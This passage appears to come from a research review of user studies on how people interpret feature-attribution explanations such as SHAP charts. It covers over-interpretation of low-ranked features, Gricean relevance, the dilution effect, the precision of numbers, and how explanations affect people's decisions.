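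For each explanation, participants judged one statement that could be settled from the explanation and one that couldn't. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation", so guessing would be correct 33% of the time. With the importance chart, 68% correctly judged the statement that could be settled, compared with 50% with a display of the model's full structure.

Half of the participants saw explanations of a decision tree that used only three of the seven features. Insulin was one of the four it didn't use. The first statement for the importance chart was either the true claim that the model used three features and insulin made no difference, or the false claim that insulin influenced every prediction, depending on the participant. Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing how people read an unused feature.

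The 68% figure covers both the tree and a second model that used all seven features. The study's regression coefficients imply about 62% for the tree alone, although the difference between the models was not significant. So roughly 38% of the 99 people in the tree group failed to conclude that insulin played no part. Fewer than that must have believed insulin mattered, because "cannot infer" also counted as wrong. Most people can evidently recognise an unused feature in a simple chart when asked about it. A feature with a small but nonzero score would be harder to judge.

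Participants did far worse on the statement that couldn't be judged from the chart. For the tree, this statement claimed that raising a person's body mass index and age would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how much each feature mattered but not in which direction, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". The regression coefficients imply that only about 20% chose it, fewer than would by guessing. Those who got it wrong were also more confident than those who got it right.

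This over-interprets a feature by giving it too definite a role. This reading is unlikely to come from the chart alone, since many people know that diabetes risk rises with weight and age. Xuan and colleagues did not compare high-ranked with low-ranked features, so their result shows only that readers supply a direction when the chart gives none. Readers could do the same for a feature at the bottom of the ranking.

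*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of single predictions, which are closer to the lists that developers use. Across two experiments, 546 people saw explanations of how a model estimated Boston house prices from 12 features. Each participant saw two of three SHAP charts: a bar chart, a waterfall chart, and a force plot, which places positive and negative contributions on opposite sides of the predicted price.

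One of the nine questions about each chart asked participants to pick a feature among the three most important or the three least important. People did well on this question and on a similar one about the single most important feature. In the first experiment, a typical participant's chance of a correct answer, estimated with a statistical model, was 87% with the bar chart, 88% with the waterfall chart and 77% with the force plot. For questions about positive and negative effects, the estimate for the bar chart was only 44%.

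These results suggest that readers can usually identify the least important features in a SHAP chart, but they don't show how readers interpret those features. Someone can correctly identify "room" as one of the less important words and still believe it helped decide the label. Collaris and colleagues also don't report separate results for the questions about the least important features.

Participants also had to say what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. A SHAP chart does not show this, as the earlier example of age and heart disease illustrates, yet 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, for example that more crime must mean cheaper houses. Participants in the *Explanation Navigator* study made the same kind of inference. People who reported knowing more about AI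 scored slightly lower on the quiz overall, so some familiarity with AI may not prevent such errors.

Another question, which may bear on weak features, asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a given amount. Few participants answered correctly, but 52% would have been right if the set had not needed to be the smallest. Many therefore included features that weren't needed, perhaps because they thought these belonged to the explanation. Collaris and colleagues think that many missed the word "minimal", which seems at least as likely.

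### What readers do with small bars

One study offers some evidence that people don't overrate low-ranked features. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five features, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. In one version of the task, the students saw bars for positive and negative attribution scores. They learned to add up the bars and choose the side with the larger total. They often looked only at the largest bars, and turned to the smaller ones when the total was close to zero.

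This is a sensible way to use a ranked list, because a small score like the −0.08 for "room" can decide the label only when the large scores nearly cancel out. Readers who do this give low-ranked features about the weight they deserve, at least when predicting an output.

At least one student, however, used a shortcut that could badly overrate small scores. The student judged that there was "more blue" influence, which Rawshan and colleagues interpret as counting the bars. Counting gives the smallest bar the same weight as the largest. In the hotel review, six words have negative scores and four have positive ones, so counting gives the correct label, "negative". If the scores for "room" and "was" were positive instead of negative but otherwise unchanged, the output would rise only from −2.25 to −2.01, and the probability of "positive" from 9.5% to 11.8%. But six words would then have positive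 scores and four negative, so counting would give "positive".

Rawshan and colleagues chose subjects that the students knew little about. This helps isolate how people use the bars, but it also removes much of the temptation to pick out features that sound plausible. A hotel manager reading about rooms and staff might behave differently. The students also saw only five bars, so they had far fewer low-ranked features to consider than someone reading a typical ten-word list.

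### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only the low end of a ranked list and measured how readers' judgements of the features changed. Nor does any seem to have put an unused feature in a list of scores for a single prediction and asked readers how much it mattered. This may be partly because, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes, researchers in this field rely heavily on computational tests, while user studies are less common.

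Several studies use related designs. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* uses planted irrelevant sentences to test the attribution method, not how people read its explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) gave analysts explanations made up entirely of irrelevant features. The analysts were less confident in their decisions than with real explanations and thought the information was much poorer, so they apparently noticed that something was wrong. But a single irrelevant feature ranked below several good ones would be much easier to miss than a whole list of them.

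A study of image recognition suggests that people may tolerate irrelevant features when the relevant ones are right. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants rated AI systems after seeing which parts of a scene the systems represented. An irrelevant background either stayed the same throughout or varied. This made no difference to the ratings of systems that represented all the relevant features correctly, so people apparently did not mark those systems down for also depending on the background. Participants rated the quality of AI systems, not the influence of features, so the study is only indirect evidence about ranked lists.

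*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses a task that could directly test whether people overrate low-ranked features. Participants see an alien patient's measurements, a diagnosis and the attribution scores, and decide whether the diagnosis used a forbidden feature. An experimenter could give the forbidden feature a score of exactly zero for some participants and a tiny score for others. If the second group answered "yes" much more often, and also thought the feature had made a real difference to the diagnosis, that would be clear evidence of overrating.

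Anyone who plants an irrelevant feature also has to check that the model ignores it. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) created pictures of abstract animals with background colours that were unrelated to the type of animal. They expected their neural network to ignore the background, but changing it flipped 2.6% of the network's predictions. Changing the shape of the animal's blocks, which was related to the type of animal, flipped 3.9%. A participant who called the background relevant would therefore have been partly right.

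The most useful change would be to ask readers a question with a correct numerical answer. Instead of rating "room" from 1 to 7, they could estimate how many percentage points the probability would change if the word were removed. The answer is 0.7, so a reader who says 5 has overrated the word. The test should include plausible and implausible words with equally small scores.

### How far the claim holds

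That comparison would be needed even if readers overrated low-ranked features on average. Ratings can't go below 1, so any imprecision at the bottom of the scale pushes them up. Suppose a word deserves a 1, and careful but imprecise readers give it a 1 six times out of ten, a 2 three times and a 3 once. Their average rating is 1.5, although they have no particular belief about weak features. The same imprecision would make them underrate the most important words. Only a difference between words with the same score would show that something about the feature itself misleads people.

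Current evidence does not show that people generally overrate low-ranked features. Where rank had a measurable effect on ratings, a low rank made people rate a word lower, and the students in the think-aloud study often ignored the small bars. There is better evidence that people are likely to overrate a low-ranked feature if it seems relevant to the task. The effects of sentiment and word type both support this, though neither effect appeared in every experiment and neither was measured for low scores alone.

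The evidence is stronger for the other form of over-interpretation, which is giving a feature too definite a role. Large majorities did this in two studies with different charts and subjects. Neither study suggests that a low rank would prevent it, but neither tested whether people do it as readily for bottom-ranked features as for top-ranked ones.

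## Why would readers assume that a listed feature matters?

In the hotel review, "room" appears in the explanation because the tool prints ten words and the review has only ten. A reader who doesn't know this may assume "room" was listed because it mattered. Psychologists have studied several habits of thought that could lead to this mistake, mostly in experiments about people, products or court cases. Only one of the experiments described here, on loan applications, used attribution scores, and its display left out the smallest scores.

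### The norm of relevance

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, and that cooperative speakers follow four maxims. The maxim of quality is to say only what you believe and have evidence for. Quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Relation is to be relevant, and manner is to be clear, brief and orderly. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, applies these maxims to AI.

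Listeners use the maxims to work out what a speaker hasn't said. Suppose the hotel's owner asks a colleague why the model labelled the review negative, and the colleague answers, because of "filthy", "cold" and "room". By the maxim of relation, the colleague wouldn't have mentioned "room" if it had nothing to do with the label. By the maxim of quantity, the colleague wouldn't have mentioned it if "filthy" and "cold" were enough to explain the label. The owner can reasonably conclude that "room" made a difference worth knowing about. It would be a mistake to draw the same conclusion from a ranked list, because the tool prints "room" even though removing it changes the probability by only 0.7 percentage points.

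Miller argues that the maxims apply to visual explanations as well as spoken ones, and reviews evidence that people follow them when they explain things. In one experiment, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. The participants explained the assault to someone who already knew about George, about the fight, or about neither, and they picked causes they thought the listener didn't know. Miller also finds that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and usually accept one or two. Someone used to explanations like these has good reason to think that any cause on a short list was chosen over others.

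Readers may draw such inferences more readily from a chart than from a colleague. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, point out that Gricean inferences are especially strong when no speaker is present, because readers can't ask what a statement meant and have to rely on general rules of conversation. The supposed motives of the source matter too. Miller describes an experiment in which people read an account of a car accident by either a bystander or the driver. They later remembered false assumptions in the bystander's account as facts, but not those in the driver's. Readers who regard software as neutral, like the bystander, might accept what its list seems to imply just as easily.

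However, a ranked list also gives scores, and a reader who follows the maxims could conclude from them that "room" hardly mattered, since printing −0.08 next to −2.10 is a clear and brief way to communicate that. Readers who apply the norm of relevance would therefore think only that "room" had some influence worth reporting, not that it had a large one. This belief overstates the importance of a feature with a negligible effect, and it is false for a feature that the model didn't use but that received a score because of noise or correlation.

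### Irrelevant facts and weaker predictions

If people assume that all the information they receive is relevant, irrelevant facts should affect their judgements. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported this in 1981 and called it the dilution effect. They asked people to predict the average grade of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. People who knew only the hours made confident predictions of low or high grades. Others also learned facts that a separate group had judged useless for predicting grades, such as how many plants the student kept. The people given these extra facts made less extreme predictions, sometimes much less extreme.

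*Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) tested whether having to justify a prediction reduces or increases the effect. In the study, 160 undergraduates predicted a student's grades from the hours studied, and judged from two facts about a psychotherapy patient how likely he was to be a child abuser. Some also read irrelevant facts, such as that the student was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. At least 80% of people in a preliminary test had rated each of these facts as having no predictive value. Half the undergraduates expected to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview, and the other half believed their answers were confidential.

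The table gives the average distance between their predictions and the neutral answer, which was a grade average of 3.0 in the first task and the midpoint of an 11-point scale in the second.

| Task | Expected an interview? | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | No | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Grades | Yes | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Child abuse | No | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
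| Child abuse | Yes | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

Irrelevant facts made predictions more moderate in every group, and the effect was about twice as large when people expected an interview. Caution doesn't explain the difference, because when the added facts were relevant and supported the same conclusion, people who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 against 0.67 for grades).

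The participants also wrote down their thoughts, and those who expected an interview tried hard to use the irrelevant facts. One thought the student's cheerfulness suggested superficiality, and therefore poor grades. Another reasoned that someone who plays sports occasionally must have a lot of energy and would do well. Tetlock and Boettger write that accountability led people to "overinterpret" the evidence, often to an implausible degree. This is very close to inventing a reason for the score of "room". Lenders and doctors who use AI explanations often have to justify their decisions to others, so the people with the most reason to read a list carefully might also over-interpret its low-ranked features the most. But the facts in this experiment came without scores, and a score of 0.01 might have discouraged some of these interpretations.

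### Dilution and overrating are different errors

Miller applies the dilution effect to AI and warns that the less relevant parts of an explanation could dilute the crucial ones. Readers could then underrate the most important features even if they don't overrate any low-ranked ones.

In the hotel review, the scores of the top four words sum to −2.50 and those of all ten words to −2.55, so the six lowest-ranked words strengthen the case for "negative" very slightly. A reader who averaged the scores would get −0.625 from the top four words and −0.255 from all ten, so the case would seem less than half as strong with the full list. This reader would have read every score correctly, including that of "room", but would underrate "filthy" and "cold" by averaging the scores instead of adding them.

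Someone who overrates "room" makes a different mistake, with the opposite effect on the overall judgement. Treating "room" as a serious complaint makes the review seem more clearly negative. A reader can also make both errors at once. "Staff" has a score of +0.05, and a reader who takes it as real praise overrates that word and underestimates the case for "negative". To tell this reader from the one who averages, researchers would have to ask about the influence of each word as well as the overall judgement.

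### Does the dilution effect hold up?

Nisbett and colleagues explained dilution by resemblance. A student who studies 3 hours a week closely resembles most people's idea of a student with bad grades. Adding that the student plays tennis and looks after plants weakens the resemblance, so bad grades seem less likely. Tetlock and Boettger also offered a possible Gricean explanation, that participants reasonably assumed the experimenter had supplied the facts for a purpose. On this view, dilution may not be an error, since people seldom make completely irrelevant remarks in ordinary conversation.

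Telling readers that the tool lists ten words whatever their scores should help if the cause is conversational, but it might do little if the cause is resemblance.

Two experiments support the conversational explanation. Miller reports that in a later study by Tetlock and colleagues, dilution disappeared when participants learned that the facts about a person had been picked at random. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (Igou and Bless, 2005) gave people positive or negative information about a product. Adding irrelevant information made their judgements less extreme, except when they had reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. To create this doubt, the experiment warned half of the participants that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. But this warning could reduce dilution whatever its cause, because it practically tells people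 to look for useless facts and ignore them.

Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed Igou and Bless's data and found at most weak support for their explanation. Neither a new experiment with 224 people nor a meta-analysis of the available studies found any. In the experiment, dilution occurred only among people with a strong personal need for structure. Kemmelmeier also pointed out that dilution occurs in accounting audits, where the auditor can't assume the other side is cooperating. Igou defended the original conclusion in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and criticised the motivational alternative. Kemmelmeier replied that the objections had no merit.

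Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to reduce the conversational cues by presenting the facts as evidence in a court case. In the study, 185 people read a summary of a case in Paris and rated how likely it was that the defendant had assaulted the victim. They then read further evidence and rated it again. The relevant evidence was that the defendant had threatened the victim, and the irrelevant evidence was that he took long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes.

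On a scale of 0 to 100, the threats alone raised belief in his guilt by 9.3 points when the evidence had no named source and by 7.4 points when it came from a witness. When people also read about his walk and his clothes, belief rose by only 4.8 points with no named source and fell by 1.4 points with a witness. The effect of the irrelevant evidence was statistically significant (p = 0.019), and Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution doesn't depend on conversation.

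That conclusion seems too strong. Participants could still assume that someone had included the defendant's clothes in the evidence because they were relevant, so the design weakened the conversational cue but didn't remove it. In the version with witnesses, an unreliable witness gave the irrelevant evidence, and that unreliability may also have lowered belief in the defendant's guilt.

In a follow-up, 100 people estimated how a jury would react. The results show how much the source of a statement can matter. When a reliable witness described the threats and an unreliable one described the clothes, adding the description of the clothes lowered the estimate from 71.6 to 63.8. When the witnesses were swapped, adding it did not significantly change the estimate. But in that case the description of the threats had already lowered belief in the defendant's guilt, because it came from the unreliable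 witness, so there was hardly any effect to dilute.

The strongest evidence against dilution is a failed replication of the task that made it famous, predicting a student's grades. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, registered their plan in advance and asked 796 people to make such predictions. Irrelevant details, such as that the student was cheerful, did not make the predictions less extreme. Tetlock and Boettger's corresponding result, for participants who didn't expect an interview, was based on only 40 people. A small study can easily find an effect by chance or exaggerate it, so the newer result deserves much more weight on the basic effect. It does not settle whether people dilute more when they have to justify a prediction.

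*The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025) also found dilution, in four studies with 2,535 people in total. Participants judged good people as less good and bad people as less bad when the descriptions included irrelevant details, and the effect was more robust for bad people. McHugh and Igou favour the explanation based on resemblance.

These results may differ because the effect depends on which irrelevant details are given. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that irrelevant information changes a prediction by changing how well a person fits the category. A detail untypical of people with low grades makes a lazy student seem less likely to have them, while a typical detail can make the prediction more extreme. If this is right, the effect of the low-ranked words in a list would depend on which words they are, and there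 is no general reason to expect them to weaken the effect of the main drivers.

### A score of 0.0132

Software often prints attribution scores to several decimal places. Zhang and Schwarz studied how people interpret precise numbers by telling 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks" and asking for the earliest and latest dates it was likely to finish. The gap between the two dates averaged 140 days for "1 year", 105 days for "12 months" and 84 days for "52 weeks". The students apparently took finer units as a sign of a more accurate estimate.

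Zhang and Schwarz explain this by Grice's maxims, because a cooperative speaker wouldn't give a more precise figure than they could justify. The effect should then depend on the source, and in another experiment it did. People read that a new type of car would come out in either "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the announcement came from the carmaker's chief research officer, they expected any delay to last 17.6 months on average if they had read "2 years" and 9.6 months if they had read "104 weeks". When it was a rumour from a fan website, the unit made no significant difference. The choice of unit also affected what people rented. For a 90-minute hike, 57% chose the cheaper of two navigation devices when its battery life was given as "up to 120 minutes", but only 26% did when it was given as "up to 2 hours".

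A score of 0.0132 could have a similar effect, although these experiments varied units of time, not decimal places. Someone who takes all four decimals seriously would place the true score between 0.01315 and 0.01325. With a margin of error of ±0.03, as in the earlier example of sampling noise, the actual range is 600 times as wide, and the true score could even be negative. The four decimals come from a formatting setting, not from anyone's decision that the calculation justified them, but a reader who trusts the tool as people trusted the research officer has no way of knowing that.

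Sometimes most of the digits are justified. In Patel's repeated runs on an income model, the score for age typically moved by about 0.0003, so three decimals would have been reasonable. Readers can't tell from the number of decimals alone whether the digits are justified.

However, a precise score need not seem important, since a reader can believe that 0.0132 is exactly right and still see that it is small. The main risk is that readers will treat the sign and rank of an uncertain score as definite. They might then try to explain why the feature pushed the output up, when it may not have done so at all.

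The choice of unit could also affect how large a score seems. Zhang and Schwarz cite research showing that people pay too much attention to a number and too little to its unit. For instance, two ratings seem further apart when the gap is 20 points out of 100 than when it is 2 points out of 10. A score of 0.0132 on the probability scale equals 1.32 percentage points, which might well seem larger. None of this research used attribution scores.

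### Readers' own views and the feeling of understanding

Readers also bring their own ideas about what ought to matter. In the word-rating experiments, participants rated emotionally charged words higher than neutral words of the same colour. Someone who knows that guests care about rooms already has a reason to think "room" matters, and may rely on it without noticing that it didn't come from the model.

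Such a reader may also feel that the explanation has made the model clear. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, a term Rozenblit and Keil introduced in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices and natural phenomena, and people consistently lowered their ratings after trying to explain how these work or answering questions about them. The illusion is stronger for knowledge of how things work than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of something assume they know how the parts work together. A ranked list gives readers the names of the parts and a number for each, but does not explain how the model combines them.

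*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested for the illusion with Shapley values. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The model used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependants. A feature's cell was red if it had raised the predicted risk and blue if it had lowered it, with deeper colours for larger effects. Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one.

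After exploring the table, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. They then wrote an explanation of how it worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw which of their answers were right. They rated their understanding again after each step. Between the first and last ratings, the average fell from 4.60 to 3.73 in the moderated group and from 4.75 to 3.64 in the online group. Ratings fell for 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group.

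Their first ratings were too high. The moderated group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Yet the online participants had rated their understanding higher after seeing the Shapley values than after seeing the predictions alone (4.75 versus 4.33).

It is less clear that the fall in ratings comes from an illusion specific to explanations. The online ratings fell significantly only after people saw their results, and most people would think less of their understanding after learning that they got five or six questions out of eight wrong. No comparison group took the same test without seeing Shapley values. The moderated group gives better evidence, because 48% lowered their rating after just writing down how they thought the model worked.

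The study also can't show how people read low scores, because the table did not colour features that changed the predicted risk by less than one percentage point. It does suggest that removing negligible features isn't enough to prevent overconfidence. The participants also had to understand the model as a whole, which is harder than understanding one prediction.

Six members of the moderated group thought aloud while they explored the table, and their comments show that their own beliefs influenced how they interpreted it. When an effect contradicted a belief, such as that people with fewer dependants are less likely to default, they looked for a memorable story to explain it. One settled on "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", added that this made no sense, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part. Some assumed that an effect must keep moving in the same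 direction as a feature's value rises, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

The illusion of explanatory depth could explain why a reader stops looking after picking out "room", but not why the reader picked it out in the first place. Someone who feels that the explanation makes sense has little reason to check whether removing "room" would change anything.

The norm of relevance alone also can't explain why a reader would overrate "room" more than "were" if both had the same score, since both are on the list. Tetlock and Boettger suggest how the norm might combine with readers' own views. They expected dilution to disappear when a fact is so remote from the question that even a motivated reader can't connect the two, such as methane storms on Jupiter in a prediction about a student's grades. "Were" is probably that remote from a hotel guest's opinion, but "room" is not. A reader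 might assume that both words matter because the tool listed them, look for a reason for each, and find one only for "room".

A study could test this by telling some readers that the tool always prints ten words, whatever their scores. If the norm of relevance prompts readers to look for a reason, those readers should rate "room" lower than other readers do, and "were" about the same. If they still rate "room" well above "were" when the two words have the same score, they are relying on what they already believe about hotels.

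## Do weak features in an explanation change decisions?

Overrating "room" in the hotel review does little harm unless it changes what someone does. The two experiments closest to testing this added weaker features to explanations that already contained the strongest ones, and found little sign that the extra features changed people's decisions. There is stronger evidence that explanations can make decisions worse, but it comes mostly from studies that changed something other than the low-ranked features.

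### A feature that counsellors disagreed with

Counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union have to assess how likely each newly registered person is to stay unemployed for a year or more. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment, run from October 2019 to June 2020, in which a model rated this risk for them as low, medium or high. In three job centres, 77 counsellors saw the rating and a numerical risk score. In three others, 79 counsellors also saw six features chosen by SHAP. A high rating came with the six features that had raised the risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each. Counsellors could keep or replace the rating, and the researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

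Wan and colleagues then looked for a feature that the model and the counsellors treated differently, and found college education. The model tended to give graduates a higher risk of long unemployment. Counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower graduates' risk ratings, apparently because they believed a degree protects people from it. Wan and colleagues inferred this belief from the group's behaviour and did not ask individual counsellors.

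The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. When college education was not among the six features, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without. When it was among them, the gap was 10.4 points larger (standard error 3.0). Most of this extra loss came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. The extra loss was 21.5 points when they changed the rating and 4.9 points, which is not statistically significant, when they kept it.

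Wan and colleagues call the mechanism causal overattribution. In their account, the explanation draws attention to the feature that the counsellor disagrees with and away from other relevant ones, so the counsellor gives it too much weight. This is plausible, but the experiment recorded decisions and confidence, not attention. The comparison also covers only six job centres. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), an earlier paper on the experiment, mentions that technical limitations ruled out assigning individual counsellors at random. If graduates found work more easily near some centres than others, that could explain part of the difference.

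The analysis doesn't show whether the feature's rank mattered. It records only whether college education was among the six displayed features, so it treats first place and sixth place the same. College education may often have been one of the weaker six. When Wan and colleagues summarised the model's ratings with a simpler regression, it had the smallest coefficient of the five yes-or-no features, 0.127, compared with 1.163 for receiving a social integration subsidy. But the regression describes the model's ratings in general, and the feature could have ranked anywhere in the six for a particular person. When it was displayed, it was never at the bottom of the model's full ranking, because the display left out everything below the top six.

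If rank doesn't affect how readers use an explanation, low-ranked features could lead them to reject outputs needlessly. Suppose the hotel's owner is convinced that guests who mention their room are usually pleased, sees that "room" counted towards "negative", and overrules the model. Even if the owner is right about the word, reversing the sign of its score raises the probability of "positive" only from 9.5% to 11.0%. Reversing the sign of the score for "filthy" would raise it to 88%. Disagreeing about a negligible feature is therefore hardly ever a good reason to reject the output, but a reader who checks whether the features make sense and ignores their scores could easily treat it as one.

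### Correct but irrelevant detail

An explanation can also affect decisions by making a model look more thorough than it is. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most people pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone passes (94.8%).

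Each of 83 online participants judged whether eight candidates would pass an exam. The baseline group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of where the candidate stood on each feature, and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real results. The information was all correct, but none of it helped participants judge whether the model was fair.

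The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups (p = 0.0025). The third group also scored higher on over-reliance, a measure of how often people followed the model when it was wrong (89.3% versus 75.3%), and trusted the model more than the baseline group did. Only three participants worked out some of the features the model used, and nobody identified all of them. Irrelevant detail strengthened support for the model in this study, whereas irrelevant facts weakened people's predictions in some dilution experiments.

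The display emphasized features the model didn't use, such as grades and class rank, but the experiment didn't test whether showing them changes decisions. The candidate's profile listed them in all three conditions, so the experiment varied how much detail people saw about them. The third group also received two additions at once, charts and the real results of similar candidates, and the results may have persuaded people more than the charts did.

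The biggest difference from a ranked explanation list is that participants saw no attribution scores. Correll and colleagues left these out because they would have exposed the model's reliance on race and gender. An exact list would have put those two features at the top and given grades a score of 0. However, a list based on conditional expectations could give grades a small score just because they correlate with race. A reader might then think that the model had considered academic ability. Nobody has tested this, but the effect would be close to the one that Correll and colleagues found, except that a low-ranked feature would cause it.

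### Explanations with no content

If an explanation persuades people partly by being present, one with no useful content, which researchers call a placebic explanation, should also have some effect. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which a researcher asked to go first at a library's copying machine. For small requests, 60% of people agreed when they heard no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was just "because I have to make copies".

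Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in information technology chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it, but four of the ten who saw a real explanation did, as did four of the ten who saw a placebic one. One placebic explanation was that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The two groups with explanations also gave similar trust ratings.

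This is weak evidence. With ten people per group, a difference between none and four could be due to chance (p = 0.09 on an exact test). The placebic text also wasn't entirely empty, since it told people they would get the best result from the recommended meal. All four who chose the salad after reading it mentioned wanting the best result for the mother. The app listed no features, so the experiment is relevant to low-ranked features only through the general idea that people can be persuaded by a reason that gives them no information.

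In a much larger placebo test using feature lists, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) asked 796 online workers which of two models for predicting Airbnb prices would be more accurate on new listings. Workers saw both models' predictions for one listing, the size of each model's error, and a bar chart of the features that mattered most to each model. Some workers saw bars from SHAP, some saw bars from the weights of two kinds of linear model (ridge and lasso), and some saw bars drawn from random numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Its last column gives the score for always picking the model with the smaller error on the displayed listing, which the instructions warned against.

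| Features in the data | SHAP bars | Lasso bars | Ridge bars | Random bars | *Picking the smaller error* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% | *50%* |
| With categories added | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% | *60%* |
| Both combined | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% | *55%* |

Workers who saw random bars did almost exactly as well as this simple rule, so they may have ignored the bars and looked at the errors, as Dinu and colleagues suggest. Workers who saw ridge weights on the data with categories did worse than the rule, so real information about features may have misled some of them.

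SHAP's lead is less impressive than it looks because the two models in its condition differed more in accuracy, which should make the better one easier to spot whatever the explanation. On the data with categories, they scored 0.65 and 0.29 for accuracy on the test listings, against 0.61 and 0.46 for the two ridge models. The random bars also replaced the whole list, including the top features. If people can make reasonable choices while ignoring an entire list of noise, a few noisy features below several good ones may do little harm, at least when the screen offers other information to use.

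### Longer lists

Dinu and colleagues also varied how many features the charts showed, from the top 1 to the top 19. The numerical data had only 19 features, so the longest charts for that data showed all of them, including the lowest-ranked. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to adding only low-ranked features.

The study found no evidence that the number of features affected how often people chose the better model. The estimated effect was 0.02 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. This probably doesn't rule out a sizeable harm or benefit, because the formula for the study's statistical model suggests that the figure is the change per added feature. If so, going from 1 feature to 19 multiplies it by 18, and someone who was right 50% of the time with one feature could be right anywhere between 37% and 75% of the time with all 19. The task also concerned which model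 to trust in general, and people might use a long list differently when deciding about a single person or review.

In the first experiment of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 online workers to estimate the prices of apartments in New York. Most had help from a model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or those two plus six more, such as the distance to a school. Some of these workers saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone in the experiment saw all eight features of each apartment.

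The design isolates the weaker features unusually well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave the two main features the same weights in both models and then fitted the other six, so any difference between the models' predictions is the combined contribution of those six. The predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test differed by about $32,000 on average, or roughly 3% of the average predicted price. For each apartment, both predictions rounded to the same $100,000, and people saw only the rounded figure. Some of the six features may have had larger individual effects that cancelled out.

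The six extra features made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model. This held in the first experiment (p = 0.14), in a repeat with lower prices (p = 0.26), and in a third experiment where people gave their own estimate before seeing the model (p = 0.42). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a clear effect only when people guessed what the model would predict, which they did best when they saw the weights of the two-feature model.

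One sign of harm is that people who saw all eight weights estimated prices less accurately than the other three groups that had a model. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.45 in the second, calculated from the reported test statistics and group sizes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. But they hadn't planned this analysis, and it compares one group with three others that differ from it in two ways, so the extra features may not be the cause. Eight weights to multiply and add are also harder to digest than a ranked list of finished scores.

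By contrast, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, found that people judged a model's predictions more accurately as they saw more explanations. Thirty people, mostly data science students, decided whether a model had correctly predicted acute kidney injury in each of 12 patients. They first saw a chart of the features' contributions, then a chart of how the prediction would change if the most important feature changed, and finally Shapley values and another chart of the second type. Their accuracy rose from 52.2% to 65.8%, and they became more confident.

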